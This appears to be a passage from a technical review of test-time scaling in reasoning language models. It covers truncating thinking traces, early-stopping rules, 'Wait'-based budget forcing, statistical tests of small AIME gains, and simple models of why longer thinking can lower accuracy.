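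The Qwen Team trained its largest models with supervised fine-tuning on long traces, then reinforcement learning, then further fine-tuning that taught them to answer both with and without thinking. The team found that a model that could do both could also answer from an incomplete trace, although it had not been directly trained to. For the flagship model, with 235 billion parameters, accuracy rose smoothly with the thinking budget on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The team takes this as evidence that the model uses additional thinking, and expects more improvement beyond 32,000 tokens. The curves show that users can shorten the thinking with a predictable loss of accuracy, but they are weak evidence about the effect of thinking for longer than the model naturally would.

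How much of a trace can be dropped depends heavily on the task. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-14B finish its reasoning, then had it answer from only the first part of each trace. Alibaba had distilled this model from larger Qwen3 models, so it was not trained on a small dataset or mainly through reinforcement learning. The AIME column covers the 2022 to 2024 contests.

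| Share of trace kept | MATH500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 22.9 | 39.4 |
| 10% | 87.4 | 33.1 | 41.5 |
| 30% | 91.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| 50% | 92.8 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| 60% | 93.6 | 57.6 | 47.4 |
| All | 94.4 | 74.4 | 63.1 |

Dropping half of every trace lowers the score by 1.6 points on MATH500 but by 19.7 on AIME. On AIME and GPQA, the last 40% of the trace adds more than 15 points. Late reasoning is often redundant on easier problems, but these results show that models don't always reach their final answer by the halfway point.

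The same experiments show that a fixed limit cuts tokens inefficiently. On MATH500, a limit of 5,000 thinking tokens gave 92.2% accuracy with an average output of 4,136 tokens, while keeping 40% of every trace gave the same accuracy with 2,473. A fixed limit shortens only the traces for hard problems, where the model often needs the tokens, and misses the tokens it could spare on easy ones. But keeping exactly 40% of a trace requires generating all of it first, so the proportional cut is useful for measurement but saves no computation.

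Yang and colleagues propose a practical alternative, a prompt that closes an empty thinking block, as if the model were to answer directly, and then opens a new one with "Okay", the word that usually starts Qwen3's traces. These mixed signals shorten the reasoning. Qwen3-14B scored 92.1% on MATH500 with about 2,590 tokens, which is close to the results of the proportional cut but, unlike that cut, a real saving.

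The method depends on habits the model picked up from its training traces. With "We" in place of "Okay", Qwen3-8B was only as accurate as it was without thinking. A small-data model trained on Gemini's traces would presumably need its own opening. Results were also weaker for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek distilled on about 800,000 examples. It scored 74.6% with the mixed prompt, 86.8% with normal thinking and 68.2% without thinking.

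### When the cut does not stop the reasoning

A limit on thinking saves tokens only if the model then answers briefly. Wu had planned to include R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in the truncation experiment, but the model kept reasoning when prompted to answer at once. Wu found no reliable way to enforce a maximum and left the model out. This shows only that the instruction failed, because Wu did not try inserting the model's delimiter.

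A model can also keep reasoning after a delimiter. Qwen3-14B seems to have done this extensively on AIME. Its complete outputs averaged 15,792 tokens, so a tenth of the trace can't have averaged more than about 1,580. When the model answered from that tenth, its outputs averaged 5,884 tokens. It must therefore have written at least 4,300 tokens on average after the cut, far more than it needs to state an integer. Some of the accuracy credited to short traces in that experiment therefore comes from reasoning outside them.

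Cutting the thinking short did end the reasoning in the s1 variant with length instructions. After cuts at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, its answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with nearly 700 when it ran freely. Its scores after those cuts are therefore a cleaner measure of how useful a partial trace is.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) ran a broader audit of ten stopping methods, five reasoning models and eight benchmarks in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. They found signs that models continued reasoning after their thinking was cut off. They also found that some correct answers had weaker justification when the model stopped early. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this weakness, which matters to anyone who wants to check the working. An evaluation of truncation should at least count the tokens in the answer as well as those in the trace.

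### Stopping once the answer has settled

Ending the trace when the answer stops changing might work better than a fixed limit. *Settle* (2026) defines an answer as stable if it agrees with every answer that the model would give at later points in the trace, including the last. A program that decides when to stop can't apply this definition directly, because it hasn't seen the later answers.

DEER, a widely tested rule, uses the model's confidence instead. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes how its released code works:

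1. At up to ten points in the trace, the program adds a phrase that introduces a final answer, and the model writes a trial answer of at most 20 tokens.
2. The program computes a confidence score, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the trial answer, leaving out the first. The score is zero unless the model follows the trial answer with the end-of-thinking delimiter.
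3. If the score exceeds 0.95, the program closes the trace at that point and the model writes its actual answer. Otherwise the thinking continues from where it was.
4. If no trial succeeds, the thinking runs until the model ends it or until it has used 80% of the token budget.

The requirement in step 2 matters because Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the rule's two parts separately on MATH500. Stopping whenever the model produced the delimiter after a trial answer gave higher accuracy than stopping on the confidence score alone. The model's learned tendency to stop, which budget forcing overrides, therefore seems to carry some information about whether the answer is right.

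Other rules stop when several trial answers in a row agree. *Concise-9B* (2026) compared such a rule with perfect foresight on Qwen3.5-9B, another Alibaba reasoning model, though not one trained on a small set of traces. Ending every trace where its answer became final would have used only 35% to 44% of the tokens, with no change in accuracy. Stopping after three matching trial answers used 45% of the tokens on a hard set of problems but lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. The model often held one answer for a while before revising it, and agreement alone did not show which answers would later change.

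*CALM* (2026) found a similar loss with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The model scored 56.4% when it finished its traces and 46.0% when it had to answer as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed.

Mild cuts reduce accuracy less. In an experiment from *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing only the last segment of each trace saved 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. A trained predictor can also help choose when to stop thinking. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports savings of 500 to 900 tokens per question with a loss of 1% to 5% in many settings.

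Training the model to stop at the right point may work even better. With Qwen3-4B on MATH500, *Settle* scored 7.0 points higher than a plain limit of 4,096 tokens while using 6.8% fewer tokens. Unlike budget forcing, this requires further training.

No stopping rule has been best overall. Nguyen and Nguyen found that none of their ten methods was consistently best, and that balancing accuracy and efficiency was particularly hard on coding and factual questions. Trial answers also use tokens, which a fair comparison has to include. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) counted 48 tokens for each trial answer and replayed 44 versions of the usual rules on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. None improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The versions that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 45.5 points of accuracy.

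The same experiment estimated the most that early stopping could add to accuracy. A hypothetical rule that used the correct answer to stop each trace at its best point gained 1.8 points on that model and 2.5 on a 7-billion-parameter model, while saving 39% of the tokens. Both confidence intervals extend down to zero, so even perfect truncation would have been useful mainly for saving tokens on those models.

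## Making the model continue past its own stopping point

Making a model think past its own stopping point might raise its score above what it gets when it stops on its own, whereas truncation saves tokens but rarely does so.

### The published scores

Muennighoff's team published scores for s1-32B with "Wait" appended up to four times and for s1.1 with it appended up to twice. Both models were trained on 1,000 examples.

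| Model | "Wait"s | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 0 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B | 1 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| s1-32B | 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1-32B | 4 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
| s1.1 | 0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| s1.1 | 1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 62.6 |
| s1.1 | 2 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 63.6 |

s1-32B's contest scores never fall as the number of "Wait"s rises. With four "Wait"s, the model solves two more problems on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is useful because the team could not have tuned the method to a contest held after the model's release.

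Scores on the other two benchmarks change little. On MATH500, adding "Wait" twice gives two more correct answers out of 500 than not adding it, and adding it four times gives two fewer. The model already answers 93% of the questions correctly, so it has little room to improve, and Hariri and colleagues warn that extra compute has little effect on tasks that are too easy. On GPQA Diamond, the first "Wait" adds six correct answers out of 198, but the gain falls to four by the fourth "Wait".

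Part of these small gains comes from the 30,000-token cap rather than from "Wait". The cap alone slightly improves s1-32B's scores, and the runs in the model's zero rows lacked it. Muennighoff and colleagues used the capped scores as the baseline when they compared different continuation words. Against that baseline, adding "Wait" twice does not improve the MATH500 score and adds four correct answers on GPQA Diamond.

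The paper's main results table lists s1-32B at 56.7% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. No row above contains all three scores. With four "Wait"s, the model matches the AIME score but scores 92.2% on MATH500 and 58.6% on GPQA Diamond. The main table uses the best setting for each benchmark, whereas a user has to choose the number of "Wait"s before knowing which answers are right.

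The added thinking was also short. The paper reports an average of 7,320 thinking tokens at the 57% point on its AIME curve, and the model's natural length is roughly 7,000. If the two averages are comparable, several "Wait"s added only a few hundred tokens per problem, so the model must often have reached another stopping point almost immediately. These scores provide little evidence of how s1-32B would perform if it thought for twice as long.

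Adding "Wait" did not change the AIME 2024 or AIME 2025 score of s1.1, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Without extension, s1.1 matched s1-32B's best score with extension on AIME 2024 and beat it by 13.3 points on AIME 2025, so changing the teacher helped at least as much as extension did. R1's traces may already contain much of the checking that "Wait" is meant to prompt, leaving less for it to add, but nobody has tested this explanation on s1.1. The team did not publish a score for s1.1 with four "Wait"s, the setting at which s1-32B did best.

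### Could the gain be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the problems that someone might have set. If a model solves a share p of Q problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Q}},$$

which for p = 0.5 and Q = 30 is 9.1 percentage points. The gain on AIME 2024 is 6.7 points, less than the uncertainty in either of the scores it separates.

That comparison is too harsh on extension, however, because both runs used the same 30 problems. A sign test makes use of this. It ignores every problem on which the two runs agree and looks only at those that changed. Suppose g problems went from wrong to right and l went from right to wrong. If "Wait" had no real tendency to help, each change would be like the toss of a coin, and the probability of at least g gains among n = g + l changes would be

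$$P = \frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{i=g}^{n}\binom{n}{i}.$$

A rise from 15 to 17 solved problems means that g − l = 2. P is 1/4 if the model gained two problems and lost none, 5/16 if it gained three and lost one, and 11/32 if it gained four and lost two. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this good at least a quarter of the time. Even with no losses, the model would have had to gain five problems, or 16.7 points, to bring P below 5%. The usual two-sided test, which also allows for "Wait" doing harm, doubles all these probabilities.

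AIME 2025 adds a little evidence, since three gains without a loss give a P of 1/8. Over both contests, s1-32B went from solving 23 of the 60 problems to solving 28. If it lost none, P is about 3%, and if it gained six and lost one, P is about 6%. These P values are slightly too low, because four "Wait"s was the best of several settings the team tried. s1.1 gained nothing on the same 60 problems. These results are consistent with either a small real effect or no effect.

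Scores can also change when the problems stay the same. Muennighoff and colleagues list batch size, the division of work across processors, and feeding a partly finished text back to the model to continue as causes. The published script extends traces by doing the last of these, so some of the answers that changed after "Wait" might have changed after a plain restart too. The team ran most of its final evaluations at full numerical precision, which reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it.

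Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured such variation by running nine models 20 times each with random sampling, changing only the random seed. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and included a small-data model (s1.1-7B), R1 distillations and models trained further with reinforcement learning. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds and varied most on the small contest sets.

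The team then re-evaluated s1.1-7B over ten seeds under its own standard conditions. The model averaged 19.0% on AIME 2024 and 21.0% on AIME 2025, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 5.5 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 4.5 and 7.8 points. s1-32B's gains with four "Wait"s, 6.7 and 10.0 points, are about 1.5 and 1.3 times these values. The comparison is loose because a 32-billion-parameter model that always picks its most probable token may be steadier than a smaller one that samples at random, and because an extended trace shares its opening with the original, so the two are not independent runs.

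The evidence that the fine-tuning itself helps is much stronger. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting point for s1.1-7B, averaged 7.3% on AIME 2025 over ten seeds, almost 14 points below the fine-tuned model. These ten-run averages have standard errors of less than two points, so seed variation cannot explain the gap.

Scores also vary with the hardware and software used to run the evaluation. When Hochlehnert and colleagues moved the same evaluation between computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores shifted by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, and by up to 6 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Two evaluation programs gave s1.1-7B scores of 22.2% and 17.7%, each averaged over three seeds. The team recommends using at least ten seeds for a benchmark the size of AIME and reporting the spread along with the average.

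Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, give a formula that shows how many runs a comparison needs. If a model attempts each of Q problems k times, the variance of its average score is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{Qk}.$$

The difference between two settings' scores has twice the variance of a single score. With 30 problems and scores near 50%, it takes about 15 runs per setting for a difference of 6.7 points to reach two standard errors, and the s1 comparison used one run per setting. The formula somewhat overstates the noise because it treats all problems as equally hard, when a model solves some every time and others never. Running more times would also not establish whether a gain would carry over to other problems.

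### Which answers change

A model can get the same score in two runs while solving different problems. In *It's Not That Simple*, Wu tracked individual answers in the published outputs of s1-32B on AIME 2024, with up to seven "Wait"s. Before the fourth, only two problems switched between correct and incorrect. Of these, the model solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two, so the score was 53.3% both times. Most answers never changed, but the score rose at the fourth "Wait", fell at the fifth and continued to fluctuate because the model repeatedly changed its answers to the same problems.

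When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model chose 9.11. After one "Wait" it aligned the decimals and changed its answer to 9.8, but after a second "Wait" it went back to 9.11. Stopping after the first "Wait" would have given the right answer, but only someone who already knew the answer would have known to stop there.

Wu also tested four other models with two "Wait"s each: DeepSeek-V3, the two Qwen2.5 chat models from the truncation experiment, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had distilled on about 800,000 examples. The table gives averages over three runs with moderately random sampling, except that Wu dropped one DeepSeek-V3 run that produced nonsense.

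| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Answers unchanged after the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0% |

For the R1 distillation, 89 of 90 answers (98.9%) stayed the same, and the one that changed did not affect the score. In more than half of the cases, the model copied its previous response word for word after the second "Wait". DeepSeek-V3 did so 87% of the time. The copies often followed a phrase such as "Let's re-check this", so a reader who skimmed the trace would think the model had checked its work.

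Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed its answers most often and gained the most, 3.3 points, although that is only three more correct answers in 90 attempts. The two Qwen chat models had not been trained on long traces and so checked their answers less without prompting, which may be why a prompt to continue helped them more.

For these four models, Wu added "Wait" to the end of each response and prompted the model again with the whole conversation, whereas budget forcing in the s1 paper intervenes before the model has left its reasoning trace. A model that has just presented a finished solution may be more inclined to repeat it, so budget forcing could produce less copying.

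Muennighoff's team had suggested avoiding repetition with more random decoding or a penalty on repeated tokens, and Wu tried both. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to about 2 ruined the Qwen chat models. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 13.3% to zero even before "Wait" was added. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still performed well, scoring 73.4% without "Wait", 76.7% after one and 75.0% after two. But it kept 96.7% of its answers each time and copied almost half of its responses exactly. The penalty helped little because the models were repeating entire solutions.

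### Forcing distilled models up to twenty times

Aghajohari's team ran a more precise test in an appendix, with three R1 distillations trained on about 800,000 examples. Whenever a model finished before using its budget of 32,000 tokens, the program cut the response at the first sign of completion, appended "Wait", and restarted generation from the question and the shortened response. It repeated this until the budget ran out or it had forced 20 continuations. The scores average 128 attempts per question, so by the formula above, the standard error on AIME is less than one point.

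| Model | Decoding | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural | 29.3 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 19.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Extended | 24.6 | 19.9 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Natural | 54.4 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 37.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Extended | 50.1 | 35.1 | 47.8 | 36.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Natural | 68.9 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
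| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Extended | 70.2 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 51.9 |

Extending the reasoning lowered all eight scores of the two smaller models, by about four or five points on the AIME contests. These losses are much larger than the noise. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that budget forcing does not work on reasoning models like these, but that is too strong for the largest of the three, whose scores stayed level or rose slightly. If the harm shrinks with size, a model as large as s1-32B might gain a little. However, three sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the 32-billion-parameter distillation in Wu's experiment gained nothing.

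Twenty continuations is far more than the two, four or six that the s1 team used. The appendix also tracks the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 as the number of continuations rises. Its average thinking grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000 while accuracy fell steadily, so the last few continuations cannot account for the whole decline. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) similarly found that accuracy did not keep rising when its prompts urged models to go on thinking.

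One trace shows how the model can abandon a correct answer. A geometry problem asks for m + n, where the fraction m/n is the length of a segment AP. After 9,287 tokens, the model finds 100/13 and correctly answers 113. It confirms this answer after each of the first two forced continuations. Both checks are sound, but the procedure still forces a third continuation, in which the model tries another approach and gets confused about the length of a different segment, AD. It notices that its figures conflict, but settles on 13/2 anyway and answers 15.

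The same table shows that Delethink, the team's own method, did help. It divides the thinking into chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program clears the context and restarts the model with the question and only the last part of what it wrote. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 with Delethink, compared with 54.4% in a single trace. Each method followed its own scaling protocol, so the two scores may not reflect equal numbers of tokens.

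Delethink continues unfinished traces, while budget forcing extends traces that the model has already ended. This could explain why more thinking helped with Delethink and hurt with budget forcing. A model that is still working at the limit may be on its way to an answer. One that has stopped often already has the right answer, in which case more thinking can only replace it with a wrong one. Delethink's fresh context might also account for part of its gain.

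### Choosing the continuation text

If making a model think longer can help, some ways of prompting it to continue may work better than others. Muennighoff's team suppressed s1-32B's end-of-thinking delimiter twice and compared appending each of three words with appending nothing.

| Text added after each suppressed stop | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
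| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The team concluded that "Wait" generally works best, but it beats "Hmm" by only one AIME problem, and all three words tie on GPQA Diamond. The table is more informative about blocking the delimiter and adding nothing, which seems to do real damage. The model then got 14 fewer MATH500 problems right. Even if that net drop combined 24 losses with 10 gains, a sign test would put the probability of a drop at least that large arising by chance at only about 1%.

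Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tested budget forcing with other model families, other keywords and models without reasoning training in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. They report that it helps in some of these cases and not in others.

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, compared the words with far more data and also trained a replacement for them. Their models were again R1 distillations, trained on about 800,000 examples. They added a new token to each model's vocabulary and inserted it wherever the model tried to stop. A model represents every token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The new token started with the embedding of "Wait", and reinforcement learning then adjusted only those numbers. The reward had one part for a correct answer and another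 for following the required format. Training used a set of 40,000 mathematics questions and took about five days per model on eight processors.

The gains were clearest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which the team used in a corrected version with 1,209 questions. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% without extension. Two forced continuations raised its score to 79.7% with the fixed word "Wait" and 82.6% with the learned token. The next table shows results with up to three continuations and a limit of 9,216 tokens. "Critique" stands for an explicit instruction to criticise the previous step and try again. The team sampled each GSM8K question six times and each AIME problem 64 times, which kept all standard errors below one point.

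| Model and benchmark | No extension | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | "Critique" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 94.9 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
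| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 35.7 | 41.3 |

On GSM8K, "Wait" and "Hmm" score about the same, and both are clearly better than "Alternatively". The explicit instruction to check doesn't help, and it lowers the smallest model's score. A word that often comes before a check in the model's own traces evidently works better than a sentence telling it to check. The learned token scores several points higher than all the fixed texts.

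These results are the best evidence that extending a model's thinking can raise its accuracy above what it reaches at its natural length. They come mostly from easy problems, on which the smallest model writes only about 1,000 tokens. A distilled model may stop too soon on questions that look simple, and continuing then lets it correct mistakes. In one trace, the model first calculates an egg farm's weekly income as $7,938, then recalculates after the learned token and gets the correct answer, $294.

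The weak results on AIME are less informative than they look, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model had almost no room to think longer. It already used between about 7,600 and 8,200 tokens per problem on average, under a limit of 8,192, so the experiment mostly tested truncated traces. The Llama model is an exception. It gained 2.7 points on AIME 2024 with "Wait", a little over two standard errors of the difference, and 5.6 points with the learned token.

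Ringel and colleagues also counted how often continuing corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one, which average accuracy doesn't show. They used a learned token trained specifically to make continuation useful. For the smallest model on GSM8K, with two continuations in the 8,192-token setting, the token corrected a wrong answer about 7% of the time and spoiled a right one about 3% of the time. On AIME 2024 with the 9,216-token limit, both figures were 8%.

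Their experiments also showed that the marking method can distort the results. A standard marking program looks for the final answer inside a box and counts anything else as wrong. The researchers had a second language model judge any response in which the program found no answer, and the figures above use this combined method. With the program alone, three "Wait"s appeared to lower the smallest model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 62.9%, whereas the combined method showed a rise from 78.1% to 80.1%. Answers were boxed in only 77% of the extended responses, down from 83% without the extension. The program alone overstated the learned token's gain, at 14.8 points compared with 5.6 under the combined method, because the token's training had rewarded correct formatting.

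## Why more thinking can lower accuracy

Forced continuation lowered the AIME scores of the smaller R1 distillations but raised scores on grade-school problems. Some studies of thinking length compare traces whose length varied naturally, while others change the length deliberately. A long trace can accompany a wrong answer without causing it, so only the second kind of study measures the effect of budget forcing.

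### Short traces are often the ones that began well

Muennighoff and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the thinking limit rose when they used rejection sampling with their small-data model s1-32B on AIME 2024. They discarded each trace that exceeded the limit and drew another, instead of cutting it short. The average slope was −35, compared with +15 for budget forcing. The lowest limit, 3,500 thinking tokens, took an average of 655 tries per problem, and the highest, 16,000, took one.

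Muennighoff and colleagues examined one problem that the model solved with a limit of 4,000 tokens but not with 8,000. The shorter trace went straight to the right approach, while the longer one backtracked a lot. They suggest that traces tend to be short when the model is on the right track from the start, and long when it makes mistakes and has to go back.

Rejection sampling doesn't save any compute. Even if a program abandoned each trace at the lowest limit, 3,500 tokens, it would generate about 2.3 million tokens per answer. The best score with rejection sampling was 40.0%, below the 50.0% that s1-32B reached at its natural length.

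*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more models. The team tested R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning; three R1 distillations trained on about 800,000 examples; the small-data model LIMO; and QwQ, an Alibaba model whose training method is undisclosed. Each model answered every question five times. The team ranked each question's five solutions by length, then compared all the shortest solutions with all the second-shortest, and so on.

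The longest solutions were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy differed much less and did not rise consistently with length. On AIME and on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, accuracy sometimes fell as solutions got longer. When a model answered the same question both correctly and incorrectly, its correct solutions were shorter on average. This held for every model and benchmark, and the gap was widest for weaker models.

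A solution's length only modestly predicts whether its answer is right. When LIMO answered each of 90 AIME problems twice, choosing the shorter solution gave 60.9% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for voting. With only two answers, voting can't do better than choosing at random. For QwQ, choosing the shorter solution lowered accuracy from 41.8% to 40.2%.

Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, so harder problems can't be the only reason long traces are less accurate. But a bad start could still cause both the length and the wrong answer, as Muennighoff's team proposed.

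Long traces can be less accurate than short ones even when cutting them short would lower accuracy. Suppose half of a model's attempts start well, finish in 4,000 tokens and are right 80% of the time. The other half start badly, take 8,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time, so overall accuracy is 55%. Keeping only the short attempts gives 80%. But if budget forcing stops every attempt at 4,000 tokens, the model has to guess on those that started badly. If 10% of those guesses are right, overall accuracy falls to 45%, because the model no longer has the extra tokens it used to recover from some bad starts. This example doesn't cover what happens if the model keeps thinking after it has finished.

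### What happens when researchers impose the length

Zeng and colleagues also made the models keep reasoning. They removed the final answer from each AIME solution, appended "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever had the higher probability under the model, and repeated this for 40 steps. The accuracy of QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation fell steadily. The accuracy of LIMO and the R1 distillations with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then fluctuated, much as that of s1-32B did in Wu's analysis.

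The team counted how often the models corrected wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. No model corrected as many as 10% of its wrong answers. QwQ and the smallest distillation lost more right answers than they gained. The other three gained more than they lost, but their correction rates stopped rising after about ten steps. Often the models repeated their original answer. When that answer was wrong, the 32-billion-parameter distillation kept it in 72% of revisions and LIMO in 54%. QwQ kept only 32% of its wrong answers but corrected few of them, so it must often have replaced one wrong answer with another.

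For each question, the team also took the shortest and longest of five solutions from the two larger distilled models and extended both. The short solutions were already more accurate on average, but they still improved considerably with further checking, while the long ones improved less.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues forced three R1 distillations (1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters) to think much longer than they normally would. DeepSeek had trained all three on about 800,000 examples. The table shows the smallest model's results as the researchers suppressed more of its attempts to stop.

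| Benchmark | Point on the curve | Average thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Natural length | 385 | 82.2 |
| GSM8K | Peak | 1,100 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K | Longest | 15,980 | 70.3 |
| MATH500 | Natural length | 2,657 | 83.2 |
| MATH500 | Near the peak | 4,983 | about 84.7 |
| MATH500 | Longest | 16,109 | 78.3 |

The 5.1-point rise on GSM8K is about 67 more correct answers out of 1,320. It is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise on MATH500 is seven or eight answers out of 500, which could well be due to chance.

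Part of the rise on GSM8K may come from the model stopping unusually early when its thinking wasn't extended. In Ringel's experiments, the same model wrote about 1,000 tokens without extension on nearly the same problems, close to the 1,100 at which accuracy peaked here. The decline is harder to dismiss, but it runs to about 40 times the natural length, and nobody has published results for s1-32B near that multiple.

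In one of the team's examples, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The model correctly calculates a profit of $70,000 and still gives that answer after 5,000 thinking tokens. After 12,000, it writes that it is overcomplicating the problem, starts over, and answers that Josh lost $10,000.

In another experiment, Ghosal's team set an exact number of thinking tokens, from 256 to 16,384. The program appended "Wait" until the trace reached that number, then made the model answer. Accuracy declined as the number grew, but this method can also interrupt a model in the middle of a check. Asked to simplify √242, one model correctly answered 11√2 with 256 tokens. With 2,048, it repeated the factorisation until the program cut it off just after "242 = 2 *", and it answered 2. Truncation probably caused that mistake, so the exact-length results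 measure the harm from extension less reliably.

### A model based on the spread of answers

Ghosal's team explains the rise and fall with a simple probabilistic model. Suppose that answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_π and variance σ_π². The reward for an answer also has the shape of a normal curve, with its peak at μ_r and variance σ_r². Write Δ for the distance between the two means and S for the total variance, σ_π² + σ_r². The expected reward is then

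$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2S}\right).$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to S gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial S}\log \mathbb{E}[r] = -\frac{1}{2S} + \frac{\Delta^2}{2S^2} = \frac{\Delta^2 - S}{2S^2}.$$

The expected reward therefore rises while S is less than Δ², peaks when they are equal, and falls after that. If Δ is 3 and σ_r² is 1, the reward is about 0.030 when the model's variance is 1, 0.081 when it is 8, and 0.038 when it is 99. When a model's answers are centered on the wrong place, some scatter helps because some of them land near the right one, but with too much scatter most of them land far away. If Δ² is no greater than σ_r², more scatter only lowers the reward.

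The team proposes that each "Wait" increases this variance, and calls the early gains an illusion because they come from randomness rather than better reasoning. To test this, they sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain what to write. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at natural length to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 near the peak, then to 3.0 at the longest length.

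These measurements show that the model becomes less certain as it thinks longer. They don't show that scatter causes the early rise, and the analogy is weak because mathematical guesses get no credit for landing close to the right answer. If the right answer is 113, then 112 is as wrong as 15.

A version with separate answers can still produce a peak in accuracy. If the language model favours a wrong answer and ranks the right one second, spreading its probability more evenly helps the right answer at first. Spreading lowers the right answer's chances when the model already favours it, as it must have on most of the GSM8K problems, since it solved 82.2% of them at natural length. For overall accuracy to rise, spreading would have had to help on the minority of problems more than it hurt on the majority, and nothing in this version suggests that it would.

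The entropy figures may also measure more than disagreement between answers. On MATH500, the model was still right 78.3% of the time when its average entropy was 3.0. Different answers alone could produce that entropy only if the model spread its errors evenly over more than a thousand wrong answers per problem, whether entropy is in bits or natural units. The figure probably also includes variation in how the model words its response.

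### A model based on repairs and spoiled answers

A model with only two states, right and wrong, fits mathematical problems better. Suppose each "Wait" repairs a wrong answer with probability q and spoils a right one with probability p. If a_k is the accuracy after k "Wait"s, then

$$a_{k+1} = (1-p)\,a_k + q\,(1-a_k),$$

because the right answers after the next "Wait" are those that survive plus those that the model repairs. Accuracy stops changing when the two flows balance, at

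$$a^* = \frac{q}{p+q}.$$

Solving for any number of "Wait"s gives

$$a_k = a^* + (a_0 - a^*)(1-p-q)^k.$$

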